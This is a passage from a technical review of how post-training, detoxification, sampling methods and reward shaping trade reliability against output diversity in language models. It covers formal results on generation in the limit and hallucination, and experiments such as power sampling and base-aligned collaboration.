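Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time, and 30% of the model's attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.34. Sound attempts score 0.56 above that on average and faulty ones 0.24 below, so training makes sound reasoning more common, even though only the answer is rewarded.

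Their proof assumes large groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Zhou focuses on problems where this assumption fails because almost every group contains only wrong answers. So RLVR can improve reasoning on most problems while losing solutions to those the base model rarely solves.

Other experiments also gave mixed results. According to Wen and colleagues, a team led by Chen found that RLVR raised pass@k significantly for k up to 1,024, with a lasting advantage on recent programming problems. Another team saw new reasoning patterns after RLVR but also lower pass@k. Which effect is larger may depend on the type of problem and the length of training.

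A base model's extra coverage is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. If only 2% of the samples are correct and no program can check them, a majority vote will discard the correct answers. Yue and colleagues therefore present pass@k as a measure of what a model could do, not of its practical value.

### What filtering out toxic text removes

Detoxification deliberately makes toxic text less probable, and it relies on a classifier to recognise that text. Albert Xu and colleagues measured the side effects on GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They tested several methods, including further training on non-toxic text and steering the choice of tokens with a classifier. The detoxified models became worse at predicting harmless text. The decline was larger for African American English than for text closer to standard American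 English, and it was also larger for text that mentioned minority identities.

The researchers trace this to the toxicity classifiers' training data, in which dialect features and names of minority groups often occur in text labelled toxic. A classifier can learn to treat these words as signs of toxicity. Perspective API has the same bias, so a method that relies on its scores can remove harmless text along with the abuse.

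Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind found similar losses in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), both for text about marginalised groups and for text in their dialects. Filtering the training data caused these losses, so a base model can have them before any post-training begins. These experiments used models much smaller than current ones. Worse prediction of a dialect makes a model less able to continue text in that dialect, but doesn't by itself show that the model has lost facts.

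Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the outputs. The raters saw no harm in many of the outputs that the classifier still flagged after strong detoxification. Lowering the classifier's score further would mostly have removed acceptable text.

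## Is there a proof that validity and breadth conflict?

The losses described so far come from particular models and training methods, and a better method might avoid them. Since 2023, theorists have asked whether some loss is unavoidable under any method. They have proved that validity and breadth conflict, but only under strict definitions of both. The conflict disappears if the learner also gets examples of invalid outputs.

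### Generation in the limit

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a game between an adversary and a learner. A "language" is any infinite set of strings that count as valid, such as all grammatical sentences. Both players have the same numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and shows the learner its strings one at a time. It can choose any order but must eventually show every string in K. After each example, the learner outputs a string and isn't told whether it is valid. The learner succeeds if, from some step on, every output is a string in K that the adversary has not yet shown.

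*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) uses a simple family of candidate languages whose strings are integers. One candidate is the set of all integers. The others are half-lines, one for each starting integer, such as all integers from −5 upwards.

A learner that sticks with the first candidate on the list until an example rules it out, then moves to the next, can fail. Suppose "all integers" comes first and K is the integers from −5 upward. No example ever rules out "all integers", so the learner may keep producing −6, −7 and other invalid numbers forever. Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for many lists, no strategy can reliably identify K from valid examples alone.

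Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can still generate successfully from every such list. At step t, their method works as follows:

1. Take the first t candidates and discard any that lacks one of the examples.
2. Keep a remaining candidate only if every remaining candidate before it on the list contains it. The kept candidates form a chain, each inside the one before.
3. Output a new string from the last and smallest candidate in the chain.

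K eventually joins this chain permanently. If an earlier candidate doesn't contain all of K, the adversary must at some point show a string that rules it out. Once K is in the chain for good, the smallest candidate is either K or a subset of K, so the output is valid. In the integer family, the learner eventually chooses numbers above the smallest one shown so far, which are always valid.

The learner loses breadth because it never identifies which member of the chain is K and may keep moving to smaller sets. For example, let K be all positive whole numbers, and let the list also contain every finite set of numbers combined with the multiples of 10, of 100, of 1,000 and so on. Whatever examples the adversary has shown, the set of those examples plus the multiples of a million still fits them, and so does the set of those examples plus the multiples of a billion. If the list has an unfavourable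 order, the learner produces rarer and rarer multiples, which are all valid but cover a vanishing share of K.

### Consistency and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether another method could avoid this loss. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for a large class of generators none can. Their learner sees random samples from K and produces a distribution over strings. The support of that distribution is the set of strings with a probability above zero. As the number of samples grows,

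- a consistent generator's chance of having anything in its support except unseen strings of K falls to zero;
- a generator with breadth has every unseen string of K in its support with a probability that rises to one.

To have both, the support must become exactly the unseen part of K.

The integer family shows why this is impossible in general. For simplicity, we ignore whether the support includes the examples already shown. An adversary chooses the examples, starting with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. These could be the examples for the half-line from 0, so the learner must eventually settle on exactly that. As soon as it does, the adversary shows −1 and then 0, 1, 2 and so on again, until the learner settles on the half-line from −1. The adversary then shows −2, and continues this way forever.

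Every integer appears somewhere in this sequence, so K is "all integers", but the learner keeps returning to a half-line that omits infinitely many valid numbers. If the learner tries to avoid this by switching permanently to "all integers" after, say, the hundredth extension, the adversary can stop extending. K is then a half-line, and the learner's support contains invalid numbers from then on.

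No finite set of examples can distinguish "all integers" from the half-line that starts at the lowest example. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the same conflict arises for every list on which identification is impossible, provided a computer can decide which strings are in the generator's support. That condition holds for any model that writes one token at a time. If such a generator had both validity and breadth, K could be identified from its support, which Gold and Angluin had shown to be impossible for these lists. Charikar and Pabbaraju proved a version for the integer family with no condition on the generator, and both groups later extended the result to all lists that fail a variant of Angluin's test for identifiability.

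On lists where identification is possible, including all finite lists, a learner can have both consistency and breadth in the limit. A model with a fixed number of parameters can represent only finitely many languages, so the theorem arguably doesn't apply to it. But with limited data, a learner can face the conflict even on a list of two languages, because there is no bound on how many examples it may need. Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider one language with all strings and another with only the strings of even length. After a million even-length examples, the learner still can't tell whether odd-length strings are valid, so it must either leave them all out or risk producing invalid ones.

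These definitions of consistency and breadth depend only on which strings a generator can produce, not on its entropy. A generator that gives one string 99.99% of the probability and spreads the rest over all the other strings in K has full breadth, although its samples are nearly all the same. Changing the temperature affects neither property (except at T = 0), but truncation can affect both. Without truncation, a language model normally gives every string some probability, so it counts as inconsistent even if only one in a trillion of its answers is wrong.

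A developer therefore can't use the theorem to calculate how much variety a model would lose for a given reduction in errors. Kalavasis and colleagues list a version of this question as an open problem. They ask how much of K a generator must still miss if it may produce invalid strings at a certain rate.

### When the learner also sees invalid examples

The conflict disappears for every countable list if the learner also sees strings labelled as invalid. Sticking with the first candidate that fits now works, because every wrong candidate differs from K on at least one string, and that string's label eventually rules the candidate out. In the integer family, learning that −6 is invalid eliminates "all integers". Once the learner settles on K, it can generate every string in K.

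Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback. Some feedback does provide invalid examples, such as a program that fails a test or a false answer that a rater marks as false. But a rejected answer in a preference pair may be valid and only less pleasant to read. The proof also requires correct labels that eventually rule out every wrong candidate, whereas developers collect a limited number of labels, which may be wrong.

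The learner in the proof is also designed to cover the whole language, but ordinary preference tuning and RLVR don't reward coverage. The theorem shows that feedback can contain enough information to keep breadth, but not that the usual training methods use that information to keep it.

### Weaker kinds of breadth

Full breadth is a strict requirement, since a generator that omits a single string fails it. Kalavasis and colleagues allowed any finite number of omissions, but validity and breadth still conflicted for generators that eventually stop changing.

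Charikar and Pabbaraju propose exhaustive generation. If the examples stop at some late point and the generator continues alone, it may make only finitely many errors from then on, and the examples and all its outputs, before and after that point, must together cover K.

This is easier than full breadth for some lists. One example is the list containing the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer. A generator can ignore the examples and output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. If K leaves out 7, the generator makes one error when it reaches 7 and none afterwards. In the half-line family, however, the adversary's earlier strategy still works. Whenever the generator has settled on a half-line, infinitely many negative numbers are missing, and its earlier outputs can't include them all because there are only finitely many.

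| Requirement | All integers and the half-lines | All integers and the sets missing one integer |
|---|---|---|
| Only new, valid strings from some step on | possible | possible |
| The same, while covering half of K by density | possible | possible |
| Exhaustive generation | impossible | possible |
| Consistency and full breadth | impossible | impossible |

The density in the second row comes from Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*. They fix an order for the strings of K and ask what fraction of the first n strings the learner ever outputs. If O is the set of all its outputs, the lower density, as *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) defines it, is

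lim inf (as n → ∞) |O ∩ {first n strings of K}| / n

The limit inferior (lim inf) is the lowest level that the fraction keeps returning to. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original method has a density of zero on some lists. Kleinberg and Wei's first algorithm guaranteed at least 1/8, according to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026). *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that the guarantee has since risen to 1/2 for every countable list, and that no algorithm can guarantee more.

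The limit of 1/2 applies even if the list contains only one language and the learner knows exactly what is valid, so it doesn't come from a conflict with validity. The adversary can keep showing the earliest string that neither player has used, so the players share the first n strings about equally, and the learner gets no credit for repeating the adversary's half. The adversary must eventually show the learner's strings too, but it can do this so rarely that the density is unaffected.

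Real training data never contain every valid string. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), Kleinberg and Wei also studied an adversary that shows only part of K. If that part has lower density α in K, the best possible guarantee is coverage of α/2, according to *Flood and Harvest* (2026). For example, if the adversary shows 40% of a language, the best possible guarantee is 20% coverage.

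A learner can also reach a density of 1/2 and still leave large gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* measures breadth locally instead of always averaging from the first string. It shows that for some lists, every learner that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions of K sparsely covered. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) proves a sharper trade-off for one list. If a learner guarantees a density of x on one particular language and y on each of the others, x + y is at most 1/2. Raising the first guarantee from 0.25 to 0.4 would lower the highest possible guarantee for the others from 0.25 to 0.1.

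*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) studies a learner that may make errors forever, as long as their rate falls to zero. Allowing these errors improves coverage only if the adversary permanently withholds a large part of K, in which case the learner can find the hidden strings through occasional risky guesses. If the learner may also repeat known strings in a fixed share of its outputs, it can reach perfect precision and recall. This fits the argument that the limit of 1/2 comes largely from the ban on repetition.

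Density results give only limited reassurance about a released model. They count everything a learner outputs over an endless sequence, during which it keeps receiving new examples and correcting itself. A released model has fixed weights, so it is more like the generator in Charikar and Pabbaraju's definition once that generator stops receiving examples. Density also depends on the order in which the strings are listed, so a learner can miss infinitely many rare facts without lowering its density much if those facts are far apart in the list.

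### Calibration and facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a separate argument that quantifies the error rate on arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. An example is what a certain person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

Suppose 20% of the training documents contain a fact that appears in no other document. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of new documents will then contain a fact absent from the training data. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to unseen claims. But it can't distinguish true unseen claims from false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

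In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets of n documents:

error rate ≥ F₁ − M − 300 × (true claims / false claims) − 7/√n

F₁ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, and M measures miscalibration from 0 to 1. With a million documents, F₁ = 0.20 and a million false claims for every true one, a perfectly calibrated model makes errors in at least 19% of its outputs. At M = 0.15 the minimum is 4%, and at M = 0.20 the theorem no longer guarantees any errors.

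The proof makes several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent draws from a world that doesn't change. Each contains at most one such fact, and none contains a falsehood.
- Far more of the possible claims are false than true.
- After training, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also prove versions that relax this.
- The model generates text without a prompt.
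- Calibration applies to claims and not to tokens. Claims that the model produces with probability z must have an average frequency of z in real text.

The result is more striking because it assumes clean data, so errors occur even without bad sources. The third assumption limits the result most. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can infer next Tuesday's lunch, and the theorem does not require it to err. The theorem also does not require errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in references to published papers, which usually appear many times.

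*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that successful pretraining should leave a base model with little miscalibration of one kind. If the training loss could be reduced by multiplying the probabilities of all outputs above a certain threshold by a common factor and then rescaling, the model has not finished learning. Post-training has other goals and can trade calibration for fewer errors, so the paper concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

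Kalai and Vempala likewise deny that hallucination is inevitable. In their setting, a model that repeated only facts from its training data would make no errors and could cover every fact it had any way of learning. It would be miscalibrated, because it would give those facts 100% of the probability although they make up only 80% of new documents. The theorem therefore shows a conflict between validity and calibration, not between validity and knowledge coverage. In practice, facts are harder to separate from inventions, because a real model may give similar probabilities to a fact it saw once and a plausible invention.

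## Can sampling-time methods remove bad outputs and keep variety?

In the theory of generation in the limit, labelled examples of invalid outputs remove the conflict between validity and breadth. A method that only changes how we sample from a finished model usually has no such labels, so it needs another way to tell good outputs from bad. Power sampling uses the base model's own probabilities, base-aligned collaboration uses a post-trained partner model, and selective sampling uses a classifier trained on checked answers. Verbalized sampling prompts a post-trained model to list several answers.

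| Method | Where the variety comes from | Extra computing | Safety tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sampling | Base model | About 9 times as many tokens | No |
| Base-aligned collaboration | Base model, used with its post-trained version | About twice as much per token | No |
| Selective sampling | Post-trained model | A small classifier | No |
| Verbalized sampling | Post-trained model | Several answers per request | Yes, with no loss reported |

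### Sharpening the whole answer

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested whether lowering a base model's entropy can replace reinforcement learning. They sampled from the power distribution, where a text's probability is proportional to P(text)^α. This applies a temperature of T = 1/α to whole texts, and they mostly used α = 4.

Suppose an answer can start with token A or token B. A leads to one complete text, which has probability 0.4, and B leads to two, which have probability 0.3 each. At α = 4, the power distribution raises A's share from 40% to 61%, because A leads to the most probable text. Token-by-token sampling at T = 0.25 lowers A's share to 16%, because B is the more likely first token.

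Karan and Du argue that this difference matters in reasoning, where one plausible but wrong token can commit the model to a solution it can't finish confidently. The method assumes that correct answers tend to be more probable. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as theirs, states this assumption explicitly.

The assumption is about exact texts, not meanings. If B's two texts are two wordings of the correct answer, power sampling cuts the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 39%.

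The sum over all possible texts is too large to compute, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method that needs only the ratio between two texts' probabilities:

1. The model writes a block of up to 192 tokens at T = 0.25.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The software accepts the new version or keeps the old one, by the rule below.
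4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block and the process repeats, up to 3,072 tokens. Later rewrites can start at any earlier position.

The probability of accepting a new version is

min{1, [P(new)^α × q(old)] / [P(old)^α × q(new)]}

where q(new) is the chance of proposing the new version from the old one, and q(old) is the chance of the reverse. If the proposals came from the base model at T = 1, this would simplify to the ratio P(new)/P(old) raised to the power α − 1, with a maximum of 1. A rewrite half as probable as the old text would then have a one in eight chance of acceptance. With enough attempts, the samples would follow the power distribution, but ten attempts per block give only an approximation.

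### Accuracy and pass@k

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, the common RLVR method, using problems from the MATH dataset for the GRPO training. They tested both methods on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and general requests (AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's). The table gives the results for their two base models, in percent.

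| | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | | | | |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
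| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |

(The two models have identical scores for ordinary sampling on HumanEval and GPQA, which may be a copying error.)

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training didn't cover. But lowering the temperature alone, which needs no extra computation, achieved 77% of power sampling's MATH500 gain over ordinary sampling with the first model and 63% with the second.

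The largest advantage over GRPO was 59.8 percentage points on HumanEval, with a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. That model was already post-trained, and the GRPO run had lowered its score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the result is weak evidence about base models.

In the pass@k results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, power sampling solved more problems than GRPO at every k above 1. It also beat ordinary sampling from the base model until the two curves met at large k, while GRPO's curve flattened below both. Karan and Du found similar results on GPQA and HumanEval, although they used a lower α of 1.67 for the HumanEval curves because it worked slightly better at small k.

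Sharpening should reduce coverage somewhat. At α = 4, a solution half as probable as another becomes one sixteenth as probable. But pass@k doesn't count distinct methods, so a model can lose most of its correct methods without its score falling. The sampler may also still be far from the true power distribution after ten attempts. Karan and Du show that answers from power sampling vary more in their probability under the base model than GRPO's do, but they don't count distinct solutions.

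### Cost, faster versions and a weaker result

Power sampling generates about N × T / (4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of attempts per block, B is the number of tokens per block and T is the number of tokens in the answer. For the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many. The multiplier grows with answer length, so an answer of 3,072 tokens would require generating 40 times as many.

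Later versions try to reduce this. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial answers in parallel and favours those that fit the target distribution. The paper reports that this runs 7 to 40 times faster than the original, with equal or better accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the power distribution differs from the base distribution mainly at a few high-entropy positions. Its sampler skips passages where the next token is nearly certain and concentrates its rewrites around those positions.

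Power sampling has done less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, power sampling reached 13.75% accuracy, compared with 9.58% for ordinary sampling at T = 0.6 and 13.33% for greedy decoding, which takes a fraction of the computation. On the 2022 to 2024 problems, it scored 10.00%, the same as ordinary sampling and below greedy decoding's 11.11%.

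The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Any method that favors probable texts risks repetition. Once a passage has repeated a few times, each further token of the loop is nearly certain, so continuing it barely lowers the probability of the text.

A variant that applied power sampling only at positions chosen by a trained classifier lowered pass@16 from 30.00% to 24.17%, a loss of 7 of the 120 problems, with no gain in pass@1. Karan and Du reported that their method, which differs from this variant, avoided this kind of loss in coverage. The main experiment also made little more than a third as many attempts per token as the original, using ten attempts for each block of 512 tokens. More attempts might have helped but would have taken more compute.

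None of these experiments measured harmful output, but power sampling, like lowering the temperature, should make harmful output less likely where it is rare and more likely where it is already common. If the continuations in the earlier examples are complete texts, α = 4 cuts the probability of the rare harmful continuation from 5% to 0.009% and raises that of the harmful continuation of the abusive rant from 40% to 58%.

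### Switching between a base model and its post-trained version

Base-aligned collaboration uses a second model for information about quality. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, first measured the diversity and quality of each model's answers. Out of ten answers to an open-ended prompt, the Llama 3 8B base model gave 8.13 distinct ones on average, and its post-trained version gave 2.58. A reward model scored the base model's answers at 1.28 and the post-trained model's at 7.62.

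Their method lets the two models write one answer together. With their best rule for switching, it works as follows:

1. The post-trained model writes the first token.
2. After each complete word, the software checks whether the post-trained model's likeliest next token is punctuation or formatting. If so, the post-trained model writes it.
3. Otherwise, the software looks at the base model's likeliest next token. If its probability is below a threshold γ, the base model writes the next word. If not, the post-trained model does.
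4. The answer ends only when an end marker is the post-trained model's likeliest next token.

Raising γ makes the base model write more of the text. In one example, the task was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The result at γ = 0.1 was a polished 150-token story about a rescued golden retriever, while the one at γ = 0.9 was plain, 45 tokens long, and ended soon after the girl and the dog reached the park. Premature endings became more common as γ rose.

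The researchers tested the method on short open-ended requests, real user conversations and story continuations. They varied each method's settings, plotted diversity against quality, and computed the area under the resulting curve, which has a maximum of 1. They also measured what share of the best trade-offs between diversity and quality came from each method.

| | Area, diversity of wording | Area, diversity of meaning | Share of the best trade-offs, wording | Share of the best trade-offs, meaning |
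|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.098 | 0.098 | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| Post-trained model alone | 0.269 | 0.104 | 49.0% | 29.2% |
| Nudging | 0.276 | 0.247 | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| Base-aligned collaboration | 0.445 | 0.360 | 24.9% | 40.5% |

(Nudging is an earlier method in which the post-trained model inserts occasional tokens into the base model's text.)

The gain in variety of meaning is substantial, but much of it seems to come from simply mixing the models. On the short requests, switching between them at random reached an overall area of 0.451, compared with 0.474 for the best switching rule. The result also depends on which models are mixed. With Olmo 2, the collaboration reached only 0.236, below Nudging's 0.281, though it still supplied far more of the best trade-offs.

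Four annotators compared the collaboration with the post-trained model alone, using 20 prompts from each of two datasets. They found the collaboration's answers more varied in 79.0% of comparisons on one dataset and 63.9% on the other. They also rated its answers higher for quality, 4.04 against 2.83 and 3.83 against 3.44 on a five-point scale. But the researchers had set both systems to have similar automatic quality scores. In the example they print, the post-trained model ran at a temperature of 1.45, and two of its three answers broke down into gibberish. The annotators may have been judging a post-trained model with its temperature set too high, so the ratings don't show that the collaboration writes better than a post-trained model at normal settings.

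The collaboration showed a more modest gain in a comparison with min-p, which used prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At equal average quality, most answers to the same prompt were still alike, with a similarity below 0.6 in 15% of results for the collaboration, 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p.

Both models must process the text, which roughly doubles computation and memory. In the unoptimised version tested, an answer took 22.9 seconds instead of 9.8.

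Wang and colleagues did not test safety, and they warn that more diversity could amplify harmful outputs without other safeguards. The post-trained model generates the first token, but that may be only the "I" of "I cannot", and the base model could generate the next word. Refusal-gated decoding could in principle screen prompts first, so that the two models answer only those that are not refused, but this combination needs testing.

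The switching rule can also assign factual choices to the wrong model. A base model is uncertain when many continuations are good, but also when it has not learned the answer. When asked which protein variant sotorasib targets, a model split between G12C and G12D would have low confidence in either, so the rule would let the base model sample one at random.

### Randomness only where errors are unlikely

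Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, address this problem directly. Their method, selective sampling, uses high-temperature sampling at most positions and greedy decoding where a random choice is likely to spoil the answer. They define the sampling risk of a partial answer x as

risk(x) = R(x) − Σ p(v) R(x, v)

Here R(x) is 1 if the model reaches the correct answer by continuing greedily from x, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the probability that the model reaches the correct answer if it samples one token v and then continues greedily.

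In one of the paper's examples, a model adding up the cost of sports clothing has to state the price of a pair of cleats. The greedy token, 20, leads to the correct total of 115, while 30 leads to 105. If the model gave 20 a probability of 0.7 and 30 a probability of 0.3, the risk at this position would be 0.3.

Computing the risk requires the correct answer, so the researchers do it only for training problems. They take problems that the model solves with greedy decoding, force each of the most likely next tokens at up to 300 positions, and complete each version greedily. They then train a linear classifier to recognise risky positions from the model's internal activations. When the model answers a new question, the classifier checks each position, and the software uses greedy decoding where the risk is high and min-p sampling at the chosen temperature elsewhere.

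Sampling-time methods could remove many errors and keep most of the variety if the errors are concentrated in a few places. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with 0.5 bits of entropy each, and ordinary sampling has a 10% chance of error at each of five positions. Ordinary sampling then avoids all five errors 59% of the time. Greedy decoding at those five positions avoids them every time and still leaves 47.5 of the 50 bits of entropy.

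Troshin and colleagues tested selective sampling with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three sets of mathematics problems, sampling 25 answers to each problem. It improved the trade-off between accuracy and diversity on all three sets. The difference from min-p was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and grew at higher temperatures. Its classifier selected greedy decoding more often at high temperatures and on harder problems.

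However, they measured diversity by counting different word sequences among the correct answers. Olmo 3's post-trained models worded much the same content in different ways, so this measure can't show whether selective sampling produced different solutions or only different wordings. Greedy decoding at risky positions may even reduce the variety of solutions, since a risky position is by definition one where the choice of token changes the result.

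The training also uses only problems that the model already solves with greedy decoding. On a problem where the greedy answer is wrong, the same rule could make the wrong answer more likely and lower pass@k. The method needs answers a program can check, so it has no obvious equivalent for stories. A developer could try replacing the correctness check with a harmlessness label, but the published tests cover only mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

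### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt. A user who wants a joke about coffee writes "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The model lists the jokes with a probability for each, and the user or a program can then draw one at random according to those probabilities. In an illustration in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the first joke has a probability of 0.35 and the second 0.25.

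Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method, connect it to typicality bias. If preference tuning has made one joke the typical answer to a request for a joke, the model returns that joke each time it is asked. The typical answer to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a list, which has to contain several jokes.

They report that the method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, with larger gains for more capable models. It also improved simulated dialogue, open-ended question answering and the generation of training data. They found no loss of safety or factual accuracy. None of the other three methods has a reported safety check. This method can pass such a check more easily than one that uses a base model, because the post-trained model still writes every token and can refuse the whole request.

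The probabilities may add little to the effect of asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers per question, the average percentage of the possible answers that appeared was:

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Request for all answers | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| Request for all answers, with probabilities | 93.8 | 87.2 |
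| Verbalized sampling's wording, without probabilities | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| Verbalized sampling's original prompt | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in the fourth. The plain request for all answers beat the original verbalized sampling prompt with both models. These questions have short factual answers, so the result may not carry over to stories. But a gain over direct prompting, which asks for one answer at a time, can't show that the probabilities themselves help.

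It is also unclear what the probabilities measure. They could be meant to match how often the model gives each joke when asked directly, how often the base model would give it, or how often people tell it. These frequencies can differ widely. If a post-trained model tells one joke 90% of the time and its base model spreads its probability evenly over 100 jokes, no single number for that joke can match both. And if the probabilities of five jokes add up to 100%, they can at best be relative frequencies within the list, not frequencies among all coffee jokes.

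The numbers a model states may be informative, since instruction-tuned models can describe distributions that they fail to sample from. But a model can describe a fair die correctly without having useful estimates for jokes. A good test would compare the stated numbers with a known distribution over many prompts. Until they pass such a test on a given task, they are a poor substitute for a base model's probabilities for estimating how common something is.

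This hardly matters for brainstorming, because the user sees all five jokes whatever their probabilities. A more important limit is that the list itself may be typical. If a model gives every user the same five jokes, each user has more choice than before, but all users together still see only five jokes.

### Is the lost variety recoverable without retraining?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that training determines the loss of diversity and that inference-time changes alone can't repair it. Their evidence for the second claim is narrow, because the only inference-time change they tested was making the Think models answer without reasoning first.

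Their detailed results are also less uniform than their conclusion that diversity recovered in no case. On a set of forum posts to summarise, removing the reasoning raised the final Think model's embedding distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On the two sets of news articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220 and from 0.092 to 0.167. These increases are larger than the one for stories, but they may not reflect useful variety, because the quality of the summaries fell sharply on at least one of the news sets, and bad summaries can differ from each other in many ways. On the questions about contested topics, the distance hardly changed, from 0.091 to 0.102.

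Base-aligned collaboration doesn't contradict the conclusion, because it brings back the base model's weights. When Wang and colleagues applied their switching rule to two post-trained models, the area under the curve was 0.014, compared with 0.474 for a base model and its post-trained version. Part of this gap comes from the measure, since switching between two similar models traces only a short curve. But the gap still suggests that the added variety comes from the base model rather than the switching.

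Verbalized sampling challenges the strong version of the claim because it gets more varied answers using only the post-trained weights, so some of the missing variety must remain in them. Olmo 3's Instruct model kept 37% of its base model's diversity on stories. If verbalized sampling multiplied that by 1.6 to 2.1, the model would have 60% to 79% of the base model's diversity. This estimate is rough because the multipliers come from other models and possibly a different measure of diversity.

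Starting from a base model can be useful when answers can be checked by agreement, as in majority voting. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy from 56% to about 80%, which matches the Instruct model's accuracy with one greedy answer. The Think model gained only 0.4 percentage points because its 16 answers were nearly always the same. But on TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's accuracy, because the most common answer was often the misconception that the question was designed to test. Power sampling has the same weakness because it also favours the model's most probable outputs.

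Which of these options someone can use depends on their access to the models. Power sampling requires the probabilities of whole texts, and base-aligned collaboration requires a matching pair of models. Someone with access only to an assistant's chat window can change nothing except the prompt.

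## Can training make a model reliable and keep its breadth?

Sampling-time methods can use only the variety left in a model's weights, unless they bring in a second model that has more. Training the model differently might preserve more variety. Researchers have tried changing the reward, the penalty or loss function, and the training data. Most of them compare the result with ordinary post-training, which is easy to beat on breadth, so a model can do better and still lose much of the breadth its base model had.

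### Making all good answers equally likely

At the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, two answers with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that this optimum gives every good answer the same probability. They call the method mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. Setting the ratio of two answers' optimal probabilities to 1 gives the condition

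r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β [ln P_ref(y₁) − ln P_ref(y₂)]

So the rarer answer needs a higher reward, by β times the gap in log-probability. A training step works as follows:

1. The model writes a batch of answers, and the reward function scores them.
2. Among the answers with a reward of at least τ, the software picks the one that is most probable under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
3. Each answer y with a reward of at least τ gets the new reward r(z) + β [ln P_ref(z) − ln P_ref(y)]. The other answers keep their rewards.
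4. The learning algorithm updates the model as usual, but with the new rewards.

Take the earlier example in which the reference model gives X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, X and Y earn 1.0, and Z earns 0.9. At β = 0.1, the optimum is:

| Reward | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.640 | 0.320 | 0.039 |
| MARA, τ = 0.95 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.030 |
| MARA, τ = 0.90 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

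Raising Y's reward from 1 to 1.07 makes X and Y equally likely. With τ at 0.90, Z also counts as good, so its reward rises to 1.18, the highest of the three, even though Z is the worst answer. MARA ignores differences in quality above the threshold, so τ determines how much quality the model loses in exchange for variety. For tasks without a checker, GX-Chen and colleagues set τ at an upper percentile of the rewards in the batch.

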